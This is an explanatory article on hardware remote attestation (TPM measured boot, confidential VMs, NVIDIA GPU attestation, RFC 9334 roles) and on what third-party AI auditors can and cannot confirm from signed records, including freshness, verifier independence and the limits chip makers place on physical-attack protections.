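# Hardware Attestation for AI Governance: What Third-Party Auditors Can and Cannot Confirm from Signed Measurement Records

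## How a computer signs a record of the software it loaded

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software loaded on it. The technique is ordinarily used in corporate security. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the examples of a bank whose systems refuse to deal with a machine that is not known to be in a good state, and a hospital system that withholds patient records from such a machine. The processors and graphics chips in AI data centres can now produce this evidence too, and AI governance researchers have proposed that auditors and regulators use it to check what AI developers run.

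The word "attestation" has two other meanings in policy discussions. It can mean a chief executive's signed statement that the company followed its safety policy, which carries weight because the executive may face consequences if it is false. Accountants use the word when an independent practitioner examines evidence and gives an opinion on someone else's claim, so the reader relies on the practitioner's competence and independence. A hardware attestation is a set of hashes signed with a key inside a chip, and it contains no promise or opinion.

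RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* confuses hardware attestation with other kinds of assurance about a model. It describes hardware isolation, then defines attestation as technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. Following a governance-software vendor, it adds that attestations document approved uses and support annual model reviews. Such documents are closer to an executive's statement than to anything a chip produces. A chip cannot measure fairness and can at most sign the hash of a program written to measure it.

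### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. For a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly this message. The signature alone does not show whose key it is. A certificate provides that information in a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. Certificates can form a chain. A root key that the checker already trusts signs the first certificate, and each certificate identifies the owner of the key that signed the next.

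### Measured boot

A server starts in stages, and Gloria Z (2026) gives the usual sequence in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Code in read-only memory (ROM) runs first and loads the firmware. The firmware sets up memory and devices and loads the bootloader, which finds the operating system's kernel and hands control to it. Servers that host virtual machines also run a hypervisor, which creates and manages those virtual machines. Applications load last, including the program that runs a language model.

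In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it, and this hash is called the measurement. An altered bootloader can't keep its own hash out of the record, because the earlier stage records it before the bootloader runs. The altered bootloader could still record a false hash for the kernel it loads, but the record would already contain the bootloader's own hash, which would not match any approved version.

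The measurements have to go somewhere that later software cannot overwrite. On many machines this is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that has 24 Platform Configuration Registers, as Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) explains. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register, by this rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

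Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. *Measured Boot Design*, from the documentation of the open-source firmware project Trusted Firmware-A, states that nobody can remove or overwrite a recorded measurement, because extending is the only way to change the value.

The rule is easy to check by hand in a toy version where registers and measurements have two digits. "Hashing" here means joining the register and a measurement into a four-digit number and taking the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The firmware's measurement is 12, the bootloader's is 45 and the kernel's is 78.

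| Boot | First step | Second step | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 12, bootloader 45, kernel 78 | 0012 → 12 | 1245 → 81 | 8178 → **30** |
| Altered bootloader (46 instead of 45) | 0012 → 12 | 1246 → 82 | 8278 → **33** |
| Original components, kernel before bootloader | 0012 → 12 | 1278 → 17 | 1745 → **96** |

A verifier that expects 30 would notice either change. Division by 97 is useless as protection, though, because an operator who wanted to run the altered bootloader could look for a kernel whose measurement is 75. Dividing 8275 by 97 leaves a remainder of 30, so the register would end at the approved value. That search takes seconds with two-digit measurements, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with a real hash function such as SHA-256, whose output has 256 bits.

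The final value is compact but hard to interpret. Nobody can reverse the hash, so a mismatch shows that something differed but not what. Intel gives the example of register 7, which covers the status of Secure Boot (a setting under which the firmware starts only software with a valid signature) along with the code and configuration of the boot manager and of add-in devices. Someone who cares only about Secure Boot cannot extract its status from the register. Some registers also differ between machines with identical configurations, or change on every start.

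For this reason the firmware also keeps an event log with an entry for each measurement. The log is ordinary data that an operator could edit. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* quotes the standard answer to this problem: the log shouldn't be trusted on its own, and the register contents are used to validate it. The verifier replays the log by applying the extend rule to each entry in turn, then compares the result with the register. In the toy example, a log that lists 12, 45 and 78 is false, or at least incomplete, if the register holds 33.

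Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM stores what another component sends it and does not find software to measure on its own. In their example of a ROM, a bootloader and a kernel, no earlier stage exists to measure the ROM, so the verifier has to trust whoever made that first piece of code.

### The signature and the manufacturer

Anyone could make up a register value, so it needs a signature to serve as evidence. The verifier (the party or software that appraises the record) first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that stops the operator from passing off an old record as new. The TPM then combines the register value with the nonce and signs the result with a private attestation key, as GyroidOS's *Measured Boot and Attestation* describes. Different specifications call this signed record a quote, a report or Evidence.

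An operator could generate a key pair on a laptop and use it to sign the register value a verifier expects. The signature would be mathematically valid, but it would not show that the value came from a genuine chip. Verifiers detect this by checking the certificate chain. In Gloria Z's simplified account, each chip has a unique secret key fused into it. That key certifies the attestation keys, and the chain of certificates above them ends at the hardware vendor's root certificate. The verifier works upwards from the signature to the attestation key, then to the chip's identity, then to the vendor. The laptop key fails this check because no vendor certificate covers it.

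The manufacturer supplies an endorsement, a signed statement that a key belongs to a genuine chip with stated properties. Birkholz and colleagues describe a typical one, a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. The manufacturer can also use an endorsement to vouch for things that nobody measures, such as the ROM. Attestation therefore depends on trusting the manufacturer for both the first code to run and the key that signs the record.

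### Trusted execution environments

A boot record helps little if the operator can interfere with a program after it has started. This is easy on an ordinary server, where whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Intel's early version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single application, which developers had to write specially for SGX and fit into a small amount of memory.

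Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, as a "confidential virtual machine", so existing programs can run inside it without being rewritten. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), currently in the form of SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a unique key. The hypervisor still manages that memory but handles only ciphertext.

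A confidential virtual machine has its own measurements. On TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, one register holds the measurement of the first firmware, and a group of runtime registers holds measurements of the rest of the boot chain. The last runtime register can also hold measurements of ordinary programs, but only if whoever builds the machine chooses to record them there. In a sample that Intel (2026) published in its GPU attestation documentation, that register is all zeros.

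### Joining the processor's record to the GPU's

Large AI models do most of their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's H100 chip was the first commercial product to address this. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) examined the system from outside, by running experiments and piecing together patents, talks and the kernel driver module, its only open-source component from NVIDIA. They found that the GPU's confidential mode works only when the GPU is attached to a confidential virtual machine on TDX or SEV.

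The GPU first runs its own boot sequence and accepts only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. It also takes measurements, because a valid signature does not show whether the firmware is current or whether NVIDIA has since revoked it because of a flaw. The GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine then agree on encryption keys. After that, data passes between them through a buffer where the host machine can access it only in encrypted form.

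The GPU's signed record contains the device's identity, measurements of its firmware and its current security settings. Software inside the confidential virtual machine can check these before it uses the GPU. The signing key derives from an identity that NVIDIA fuses into the silicon during manufacture and says it never exposes to software, firmware or the host system. Gu and colleagues could not establish which component on the chip does the signing, because NVIDIA's patents and a presentation they consulted disagree. They are probably right that this makes no difference to users, but it illustrates how much an outside auditor has to rely on published descriptions of the mechanism.

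At this point there are two signed records, from two companies' chips. Intel describes how its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, joins them:

1. Client software collects one record from the confidential virtual machine and one from the GPU driver, and sends both to Intel.
2. Intel's service checks the processor's record and forwards the GPU's record to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
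3. NVIDIA's service fetches the reference values, which are the measurements to expect from approved firmware and drivers. It checks the certificates, compares the measurements and returns a signed result. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, give this sequence in more detail.
4. Intel's service checks the certificate on NVIDIA's result and embeds that result in its own signed verdict.

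NVIDIA's own description differs a little: its service checks the processor's measurements and the GPU's report as one bundle. Either way, the check typically happens once, at start-up. After it passes, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The commercial purpose is to let a company run a valuable model on somebody else's machines.

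Intel also supports checking the GPU alone but warns that this is not a complete solution. The GPU's record identifies firmware and driver versions. The program that sends work to the GPU runs in the confidential virtual machine, and only the processor's record can cover it. One request to Intel's service covers up to eight GPUs, so a cluster of 10,000 would need at least 1,250 requests.

### Who produces the record, who appraises it and who relies on it

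The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set out a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, published in January 2023. In it, Birkholz and colleagues define each role by what it produces and consumes. They did not have AI regulators in mind, but the roles apply to AI regulation with little adjustment.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it produces | Counterpart in AI oversight |
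|---|---|---|
| Attester | The signed record ("Evidence") | The operator's machine |
| Endorser | Endorsements | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Reference values | The chip maker for its firmware; whoever builds or approves the remaining software |
| Verifier | A verdict ("Attestation Result") | An appraising body or an online service |
| Relying party | A decision | The auditor or regulator |

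The regulator can get a verdict on the record in two ways. In what the RFC calls the passport model, the operator's machine sends its record to a verifier, receives a signed verdict and presents that verdict to the regulator. The regulator never receives the record, which may contain sensitive details about the operator's systems. In the background-check model, the regulator receives the record and sends it to a verifier. In both models, the regulator has to decide which verifiers to trust, and in practice it does so by storing their public keys.

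The architecture allows one organisation to hold all of these roles. A firm that checks its own laptops holds nearly all of them, which is harmless, but separation matters in oversight. If an AI company ran the verifier and also chose the reference values, the regulator would be relying on the company's assessment of itself. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, treats the separation of verifier from relying party as RFC 9334's main contribution to AI accountability. The commercial services fall somewhat short of that ideal because the hardware vendor, NVIDIA, endorses its GPUs, supplies their reference values and runs the service that issues the verdict.

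### Why AI governance took this up

Suppose a developer claims that the model it serves to the public is the one an outside body tested. An auditor checking this claim would ordinarily want access to the servers and weights, and perhaps to users' conversations. But developers guard weights as trade secrets, and users may object to having their conversations read. If the machine measured the weights file by hashing it when it loaded, the auditor can instead compare that hash with the hash of the tested file, without seeing the weights.

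*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) is an early statement of the idea. It looks for ways AI developers can make claims that others can verify, and it recommends work on security features for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. The paper predates the H100, and the hardware it called for was not yet on sale.

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 go further. Gloria Z suggests that a machine could prove that every request to a model passes through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, without anyone reading what users wrote. The argument is partly economic. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller firm, Tinfoil, already sell or run private AI services on confidential virtual machines, and a customer's app checks the signed record before it sends any data. An auditor would do almost the same check, so companies would already have built most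 of the necessary tools for their own profit. That seems more likely than companies building them for a regulator. Gloria Z also considers treaties between rival states, where the incentive to cheat is far stronger than in the market for private chatbots. Gloria Z is more cautious about this use and considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware itself the biggest problem.

Sokolov tests a narrower claim, that an output came from the model version the operator says it deployed, running on unmodified hardware. The experiment simulated a TPM in software on one workstation. One register held a stand-in for the model's measurement, and the signature covered a nonce and the hash of the recorded outcome. An unaltered record passed. When Sokolov put a different model measurement into the register, the signature remained valid, but the check detected that the register no longer matched the reference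 value. The check also detected an old record sent in reply to a new nonce and a forged outcome attached to a genuine record.

So the test shows that the protocol works as designed. It does not show how strong real hardware is, as Sokolov says, and it used a made-up digest for the "model" instead of hashing an actual file of weights. In practice, a signed record can identify a model only if the operator's software measures the model, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do.

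## What a passed check establishes

Suppose a developer may serve the public only the model that an outside body has tested. In October a regulator asks about an answer that the service gave in March, and the operator produces a signed record from that day with a verdict of "pass". To get from there to "the operator complied", the regulator has to accept five premises:

1. Only a genuine chip could have signed the record.
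2. The record is fresh, and it belongs to the event in question.
3. The measurement covers everything that affects the behaviour the rule is about.
4. The measured software does what the rule requires.
5. The records cover all the relevant computation and are true of it.

If one premise fails, the operator may still have complied, but the record is no longer evidence of it. A regulator who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 59 per cent sure that all five hold.

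The verifier's software checks signatures and compares strings to confirm that a key with the right certificate signed the record, that the nonce matches and that the measurements equal the reference values. These checks cannot show what the approved program does with a dangerous request, or whether the operator has a second data centre that sends no records. This section covers premise 2, and later sections test the other four, including the possibility that someone has stolen or misused the signing key.

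### Showing that a record is fresh

A signature stays valid indefinitely, so an operator could start approved software on Monday, collect a signed record, start different software on Tuesday and answer Tuesday's inspection with Monday's record. This is called a replay. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) describes three ways to date a record: timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers.

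With a timestamp, the machine signs the time along with the measurements, and the verifier rejects any record older than a set limit. This requires a clock that the verifier can trust, but many TEEs have no clock and take the time from the host machine. That may be tolerable when a company inspects its own laptops, but in oversight the operator controls the host. On Monday, while the approved software is still running, the operator could set the clock forward to Tuesday and prepare Tuesday's record in advance.

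A nonce avoids the problem because the operator cannot predict it. If the verifier's random number comes back inside the signed record, the chip must have signed after the verifier generated that number. The verifier needs only its own clock:

age of signature ≤ time of appraisal − time the nonce was sent

If the verifier sends the nonce at 12:00:00 and appraises the reply at 12:00:04, the signature is at most four seconds old. Using a nonce requires an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to remember every nonce it has sent.

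The measurements under that signature can be much older. A machine may measure its firmware at start-up, store the result and sign it weeks later when a nonce arrives. The IETF document makes the signer responsible for ensuring that the values still hold. If the machine also reports how long it waited between measuring and signing, the verifier can add the two intervals:

age of measurement ≤ (time of appraisal − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

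With a reported wait of 30 days, the limit in the example becomes 30 days and four seconds. The machine supplies the 30-day figure itself, so the verifier has to decide whether to believe it. An old measurement can still be accurate, since firmware that loaded a month ago may well still be running. The danger is that something has changed since then without a new measurement.

Epoch identifiers suit large fleets because the verifier doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each of, say, 10,000 GPUs. A distributor sends the same identifier to every machine and verifier at regular intervals, and each machine includes the latest one in its records. The verifier accepts any record with a recent identifier. This dates records less precisely than nonces do. If a new identifier goes out every hour and the verifier accepts the current and previous ones, a record can be almost two hours old.

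Someone who delays the scheme's epoch identifiers on their way to the verifier can make the verifier accept a record from a past epoch as fresh. According to the IETF document, a connection that detects dropped or reordered messages does not prevent this. A regulator would therefore want to receive the identifiers over a connection that the operator does not control.

### A fresh record can still miss the event

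All three methods date the signature, but the regulator is asking about an answer the model gave, and the machine's state can change immediately after signing. On NVIDIA's systems the check typically happens once, at start-up, which NVIDIA presents as an advantage because it adds no delay to individual requests. If the check ran at 09:00 and the model gave a harmful answer at 15:00, the record would be six hours old by then.

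More frequent checks narrow the gap. Keylime, which Sokolov describes as the existing system closest to his proposal, appraises TPM records continuously. A restart is especially suspect because it is the obvious time to change the software. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) advise in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* that, where trust depends on a continuous connection, the verifier should discard all its earlier conclusions about a machine if a reboot breaks that connection.

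Investigations after the fact are harder still. For a regulator in October to verify what was running in March, someone other than the operator must have sent a nonce in March. The regulator needs to know both when the nonce was sent and when the reply arrived, because an operator could leave the March nonce unanswered, start the approved software in September, and sign the record then. Both dates should come from a source other than the operator.

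An operator can also replay a verdict. In the passport model, where the operator collects a verdict and presents it to the regulator, last month's verdict would look as authentic as today's. To guard against this, the regulator can issue a second nonce, which the machine signs together with the verdict. Alternatively, the verdict can include the nonce from the original record, so that the regulator can make the comparison itself. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft about certificate requests, describes the second method.

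### Tying the record to one output

A record can be tied more closely to an event if the chip signs something about the event itself. A TPM accepts a small piece of extra data, known as qualifying data, and signs it along with the register values. Intel's SGX has a similar field. The procedure, called output binding, goes like this:

1. The auditor sends a nonce.
2. Software on the machine hashes the output, which might be a model's answer or the result of an agent's action.
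3. The software combines this hash with the nonce and passes the combination to the TPM.
4. The TPM signs the combination together with its register values.
5. The auditor hashes the output it received, repeats the combination and compares the result with the signed data.

If the operator later changes one word of the output, step 5 fails. The record contains only the hash, so the operator can keep the output confidential until an auditor has reason to ask for it.

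Sokolov's experiment tested this procedure on an "action evidence package", a signed log that an AI agent's own software writes. Each entry records an action, its authorisation and its result. The package could still look in order if someone had swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. The signed hardware record is supposed to reveal such changes.

Sokolov tested four cases, using a small program as the verifier. It checked the signature and the qualifying data, then compared the emulated TPM's registers with a recorded good state.

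| Case | Result of the check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, new nonce | Signature valid, registers match the reference values | Attested |
| Different digest in the model's register | Signature valid, registers differ from the reference values | Contested |
| Old record sent in reply to a new nonce | Nonce check fails | Expired |
| Forged outcome presented with a genuine record | Outcome does not fit the signed data | Rejected before any verdict |

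These results follow from how hashes and signatures work, and any other result would have indicated a bug. The separate "Expired" and "Contested" verdicts are useful because an auditor would request a new record if the old one were stale, but would ask for an explanation if there were a mismatch. In the "Contested" case, which Sokolov considers the most interesting kind of failure, the action was properly authorised according to the package, and only the hardware record showed that something was wrong.

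Sokolov acknowledges other limits of the test besides the emulated TPM and the made-up digest for the model. The stand-in verifier did not check endorsements, so premise 1 remains untested. The action was synthetic. The only cause of expiry in the test was an old nonce, although Sokolov's definition also covers lapsed certificates and reference values.

Even on real hardware, a TPM signs whatever data it receives and has no information about where a hash came from. Output binding therefore shows only that a machine with certain register values signed the hash of a certain output. It shows that the approved model produced that output only if the software that passed the hash to the TPM was also measured and passes on only hashes of the model's real outputs. Otherwise, an operator could write an answer by hand and have the chip sign its hash. Output binding thus strengthens premise 2 only if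 premises 3 and 4 hold.

The auditor also cannot settle the matter by running the model again, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Sokolov points out that the output is still bound to the machine's state, despite this randomness. But the auditor can no longer derive the same output independently. For that, the machine would also have to measure its sampling settings and the state of its random number generator. Even then, the auditor would need the same numerical set-up, because rounding on parallel hardware depends on the order of the additions.

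### A verdict is a judgement about a record

A verifier judges the measurements in a signed record against an appraisal policy, which is someone's rules for which measurements are acceptable. The policy may require a value to equal a reference value, fall within a range, belong to an approved set or agree with another value in the record. The statement "The machine passed attestation" is therefore incomplete without the policy and reference values the verifier used.

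In the IETF architecture, the verifier's owner writes the policy for judging records, and the relying party's owner writes the policy for using verdicts. A regulator can thus refuse a "pass" that is too old or comes from a verifier it does not accept. An attacker who can alter the verifier's policy or reference values can change the verdict without touching the record, so the auditor needs to know how the verifier obtained and protected them.

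Verdicts can be a plain yes or no, or they can contain more detail. The IETF is drafting a common vocabulary for the detailed kind, known as AR4SI after the initials of its title. The version of May 2026 is a working document, due to expire on 19 November 2026. In it, Voit and colleagues express each finding as a whole number between −128 and 127, in four tiers:

| Tier | Standard values | Meaning |
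|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | The verifier asserts nothing: the record was insufficient or contained unknown elements, or the verifier malfunctioned |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier affirms this aspect of the machine |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier warns about this aspect |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in this respect |

The other negative numbers are for reasons that individual verifiers define for themselves. There are eight aspects to score:

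- the identity of the particular machine
- its configuration
- the programs in its memory
- its files
- its hardware and firmware
- whether outsiders can read its memory
- whether it encrypts stored secrets
- whether the data it uses come from trustworthy sources

If several values fit, the verifier has to choose from the worst tier that applies. If the verifier leaves an aspect out, the relying party should treat that aspect as a 0, so a missing score never counts as a pass.

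The tiers can hide a difference that matters to an auditor of AI systems. For programs in memory, values of 2 and 3 are both "Affirming", but 2 means that only approved programs loaded during and after start-up, while 3 covers start-up alone. The program that runs a language model typically loads after start-up, so an auditor who looked only at the tier could miss that nobody had checked it.

None of the eight aspects concerns what a model does, so a machine could score "Affirming" on all of them while running an approved program that answers every dangerous question. Under the draft, verifiers should publish the kinds of evaluation they perform, but they do not have to prove how they reached a particular score.

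### What NVIDIA's service returns

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service uses its own vocabulary instead of AR4SI's. It returns one signed token with the overall result, true or false, plus a token for each device. The tokens follow a published format for such statements, which NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its claims identifies as RFC 9711. The device tokens hold the interesting material. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, they include:

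- whether the nonce in the record matches the one sent to the GPU
- whether the measurements match the reference values
- the versions of the driver and of the GPU's firmware
- the expiry date and revocation status of the certificates
- whether secure boot is on and whether debugging facilities are enabled
- the hardware model and a unique identifier

The service also returns a warning if NVIDIA has revoked a certificate with the reason "CERT_HOLD". An auditor who read only the overall result would miss this warning and the version numbers. The list has no entry for model weights, prompts or outputs. A "true" result describes the state of a GPU and its driver, and would be the same whichever model the GPU was running.

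Vendors are now trying to standardise verdicts that cover the processor as well. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, engineers at Intel, NVIDIA and Microsoft propose a common format for verdicts on Intel machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). A shared format would make verdicts easier to compare, though each verifier would still need a policy.

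### One record, two verdicts

A hypothetical GPU record lists driver version 550.90.07, a sample version from NVIDIA's documentation. A cloud customer wants to know that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. A regulator wants to know this too, but it also accepts only drivers from version 560 onwards (a hypothetical cut-off) because it considers older ones insufficiently protected.

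| Item | In the record | Customer's policy | Regulator's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Valid | Must be valid: met | Must be valid: met |
| Nonce | Matches | Must match: met | Must match: met |
| Measurements | Match NVIDIA's reference values for this version | Must match: met | Must match: met |
| Debugging facilities | Disabled | Must be disabled: met | Must be disabled: met |
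| Driver version | 550.90.07 | Any version with reference values: met | 560 or later: **not met** |
| Verdict | | **Pass** | **Fail** |

Both verdicts are correct. The operator could truthfully tell the regulator that its GPU had passed attestation, but the regulator would learn very little about whether the GPU met the regulator's own rule. To find out, the regulator would have to ask for the policy used in the check, or take the record and apply its own policy.

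### How independent is an outside verifier?

An operator that sets its own policy has reason to make it lenient. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. The group reasonably uses this to argue for more reliable attestation. But a strict policy also costs the operator money whenever it produces a false alarm, and an operator checking its own work would feel that cost long before any benefit to the public.

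The software allows a choice of verifier. NVIDIA's attestation library, for example, can check a record locally or send it to a remote service. On Google's cloud, Google is the hardware operator and also provides the standard verifier. Kolga and Lo (2025) explain in *Innovate with Confidential Computing* that this verifier checks records against endorsed values and "Google's internal security policies". For customers who need the operator and verifier to be separate, Google also offers Intel's verification service on some of its Intel-based machines.

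That is an improvement, but it replaces the operator with a chip maker. Intel appraises the record from its own processor but relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPU's record. So a customer who chose Intel to get an outside verifier would still receive NVIDIA's judgement of its own hardware.

In June 2026 DigiCert (2026), which issues website certificates and makes neither the chips nor the cloud, announced that it would validate workloads on Google Cloud as a "neutral third-party root of trust". The announcement followed a year of joint work with Google and presents the service as a complement to the cloud provider's own attestation. It does not identify the measurements DigiCert will appraise, the policy it will apply or the source of its reference values. An auditor would need all three before treating a DigiCert verdict as independent of Google's. DigiCert's experience with certificates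 is not a substitute for this information, because a sound certificate can be issued under a weak policy.

Even a verifier with its own policy may depend on the operator for part of the record. On Google's machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, AMD's processor handles the launch measurements, but according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, a virtual TPM handles those of the bootloader, kernel and later programs. The virtual TPM is part of Google's own platform. A verifier may also depend on the operator for reference values. If a government compelled a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build, and the provider also supplied the reference value, the measurement would match. The Trusted Computing Group therefore gives an opaque hash no meaningful weight in this situation.

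The regulator can at least check the verifier's own software, because a verifier can produce a signed record about itself before anyone relies on its verdicts. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation service describes the service as running in an attested enclave. This protects against tampering but does not help a regulator who disagrees with the policy the service applies.

### When a past pass loses its value

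Suppose a verifier appraises a machine on 3 March, finds genuine, supported firmware, and gives the hardware a 2 ("Affirming" in the AR4SI vocabulary). On 20 May the manufacturer discloses a flaw in that firmware version. The March record is unchanged and its signature is still valid, but a verifier appraising it again should now give the hardware a 32, for genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities, or a 96 if the flaw is bad enough.

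How much this weakens the March evidence depends on the flaw. A flaw that only lets an attacker crash the machine leaves the record as believable as before. But some flaws let a device misreport its own state, a case the Trusted Computing Group singles out. In that case, the March record is weak evidence even about March, because the flaw already existed in March and the operator may have found it before the manufacturer did. The regulator can no longer use the record to rule out cheating, although the flaw doesn't show that any occurred. New firmware will restore trust only in later records.

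An expiry date on the verdict would not solve this, because nobody in March could have known when the disclosure would come. Voit and colleagues allow a relying party to track when a verifier's confidence expires but leave the mechanism undefined. A regulator therefore needs a way to find every past verdict that depended on a given firmware version and reappraise the records behind them.

A regulator can use a second appraisal to determine whether the operator met its obligations in March or whether to believe the record today. It should apply the March policy and reference values to the first question and the current ones to the second. An operator may have done everything required of it and still have produced evidence that is now worthless, and penalising the operator for that would be unfair.

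Either appraisal is possible only if somebody kept the ingredients:

- **The raw record**, with its event log. A verdict of "true" cannot be appraised again, and without the log the registers are hard to interpret. If the record was tied to an output, the auditor also needs that output.
- **The nonce**, with the times at which the verifier sent it and received the reply.
- **The policy** that the verifier applied, in the exact version.
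- **The reference values** of that date. A vendor may since have withdrawn or replaced them.
- **The endorsements**, including the certificate chain and the revocation status on the day.

Keeping only the verdict is easier. Google, for example, offers verdicts that anyone can check offline against a root certificate, as Kolga and Lo describe. Years later, that check would still confirm that Google issued the verdict, but not whether Google would still issue the same one.

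The passport model makes this harder because the regulator never receives the record. The regulator would have to require the verifier to keep the full set, or arrange for another body to hold it. Operators have a legitimate objection to handing everything over. According to the IETF document, records can reveal which machines run weak firmware, and policies and reference values can show attackers how the defences work. Leaving a sealed copy with a third party would meet most of that objection, provided nobody could alter it unnoticed.

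## Trust in the chip maker and protection from the operator

Premise 1 is that only a genuine chip could have signed the record. The verifier's evidence for this is the certificate chain. The chain shows that the chip maker, or someone using its authority, certified the key, but not where the key was when the record was signed.

### Who makes and certifies the keys

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA generate the secret keys, fuse them into their chips and run the certificate authorities that certify those keys. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can get a new key certified, could in principle sign a record containing any measurements they choose, without needing the chip.

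Suppose an operator has an attestation key that the verifier trusts on a laptop. When the regulator sends a nonce, the operator copies the reference values of the approved software, adds the nonce and signs. Every check succeeds, so the verifier returns a pass even though the approved software never ran. Sending nonces more often does not help, because the laptop can sign a response to each one.

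The operator could get a certified key by copying one out of a genuine chip, and it has many chips to try. It could also try to get a certificate for a key that was never in a chip. That requires access to the chip maker's signing system, so the threat comes from a corrupt employee, an intruder, or a government with legal power over the chip maker.

A flaw in the chip maker's code can have the same effect without anyone stealing a key. Intel reports that a joint security review with Microsoft found several vulnerabilities in TDX. Three of them let an attacker defeat its central protections, either by forging a confidential virtual machine's attestation data or by taking over the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates those machines. After reviewing TDX, Google concluded that confidential computing needs repeated refinement and other security controls around it.

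### What the chip makers promise

The typical TEE customer is a company that rents somebody else's machine and worries about hackers, other tenants and the cloud provider's administrators. In its description of TDX, Intel lists the platform's administrator, the host operating system and the hypervisor among the things a confidential virtual machine does not have to trust, and everything it lists as trusted comes from Intel.

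This threat model assumes that the administrator attacks through software. An employee could also physically tamper with the machine, but locked cages and cameras discourage that, and a cloud provider that attacked its own customers would soon lose them. In an audit, the operator under suspicion owns the machine, the cage and the cameras, so these physical safeguards do not protect against the operator.

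SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that in 2025 academics with physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 obtained attestation keys from servers with the latest TEE technology. The attack also affects GPU attestation, because the GPU's record covers only firmware and driver versions. An operator who can forge the processor's record can therefore pair it with a genuine GPU record.

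The chip makers did not treat this as a failure of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the problem extends to the company's newer server processors and does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. On another page, Intel accepts that physical attacks can reach SGX attestation keys and says relying parties "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

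That is reasonable advice for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with well-guarded buildings. A regulator has to take it more literally, to mean that Intel and AMD do not claim their records remain reliable after the operator has opened the machine.

NVIDIA claims broader protection, even against "anyone with physical access to the servers", according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). This seems doubtful, because the GPU's protected mode depends on an Intel or AMD processor whose maker excludes physical attacks from its protections. The article also quotes security veteran Moore, who finds the exclusion surprising because he regards protection against physical access as the whole point of the technology. Some users add their own protections. Meta says, according to the article, that WhatsApp's system would stop an attacker from impersonating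 its servers, though Meta did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets.

Some software attacks are out of scope as well. A side channel leaks information through by-products of computing, such as timing or patterns of memory access. AMD's *SNPeek* and *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* treat side channels that a malicious hypervisor could exploit as outside the company's threat model, although AMD has added features to newer processors that address some of them. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) concerns a similar leak, which Intel says careful programming inside the TEE can prevent. In an audit, the company that writes the program may also run the host, and it might tolerate a leak that reveals a secret the auditor wanted to keep from it.

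Vendors' responses in 2026 have been mixed. In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described a different physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD again called the attack outside its threat model but supplied fixes as an extra layer of defence. The fixes help, but an auditor can't count on AMD to supply them for the next attack.

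### A signed statement of ownership

Intel's other response is to help customers find out whose building a machine is in. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 IETF draft by Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier compares the machine's identifier in the statement with the one in the signed record and, if they match, passes on the owner's name.

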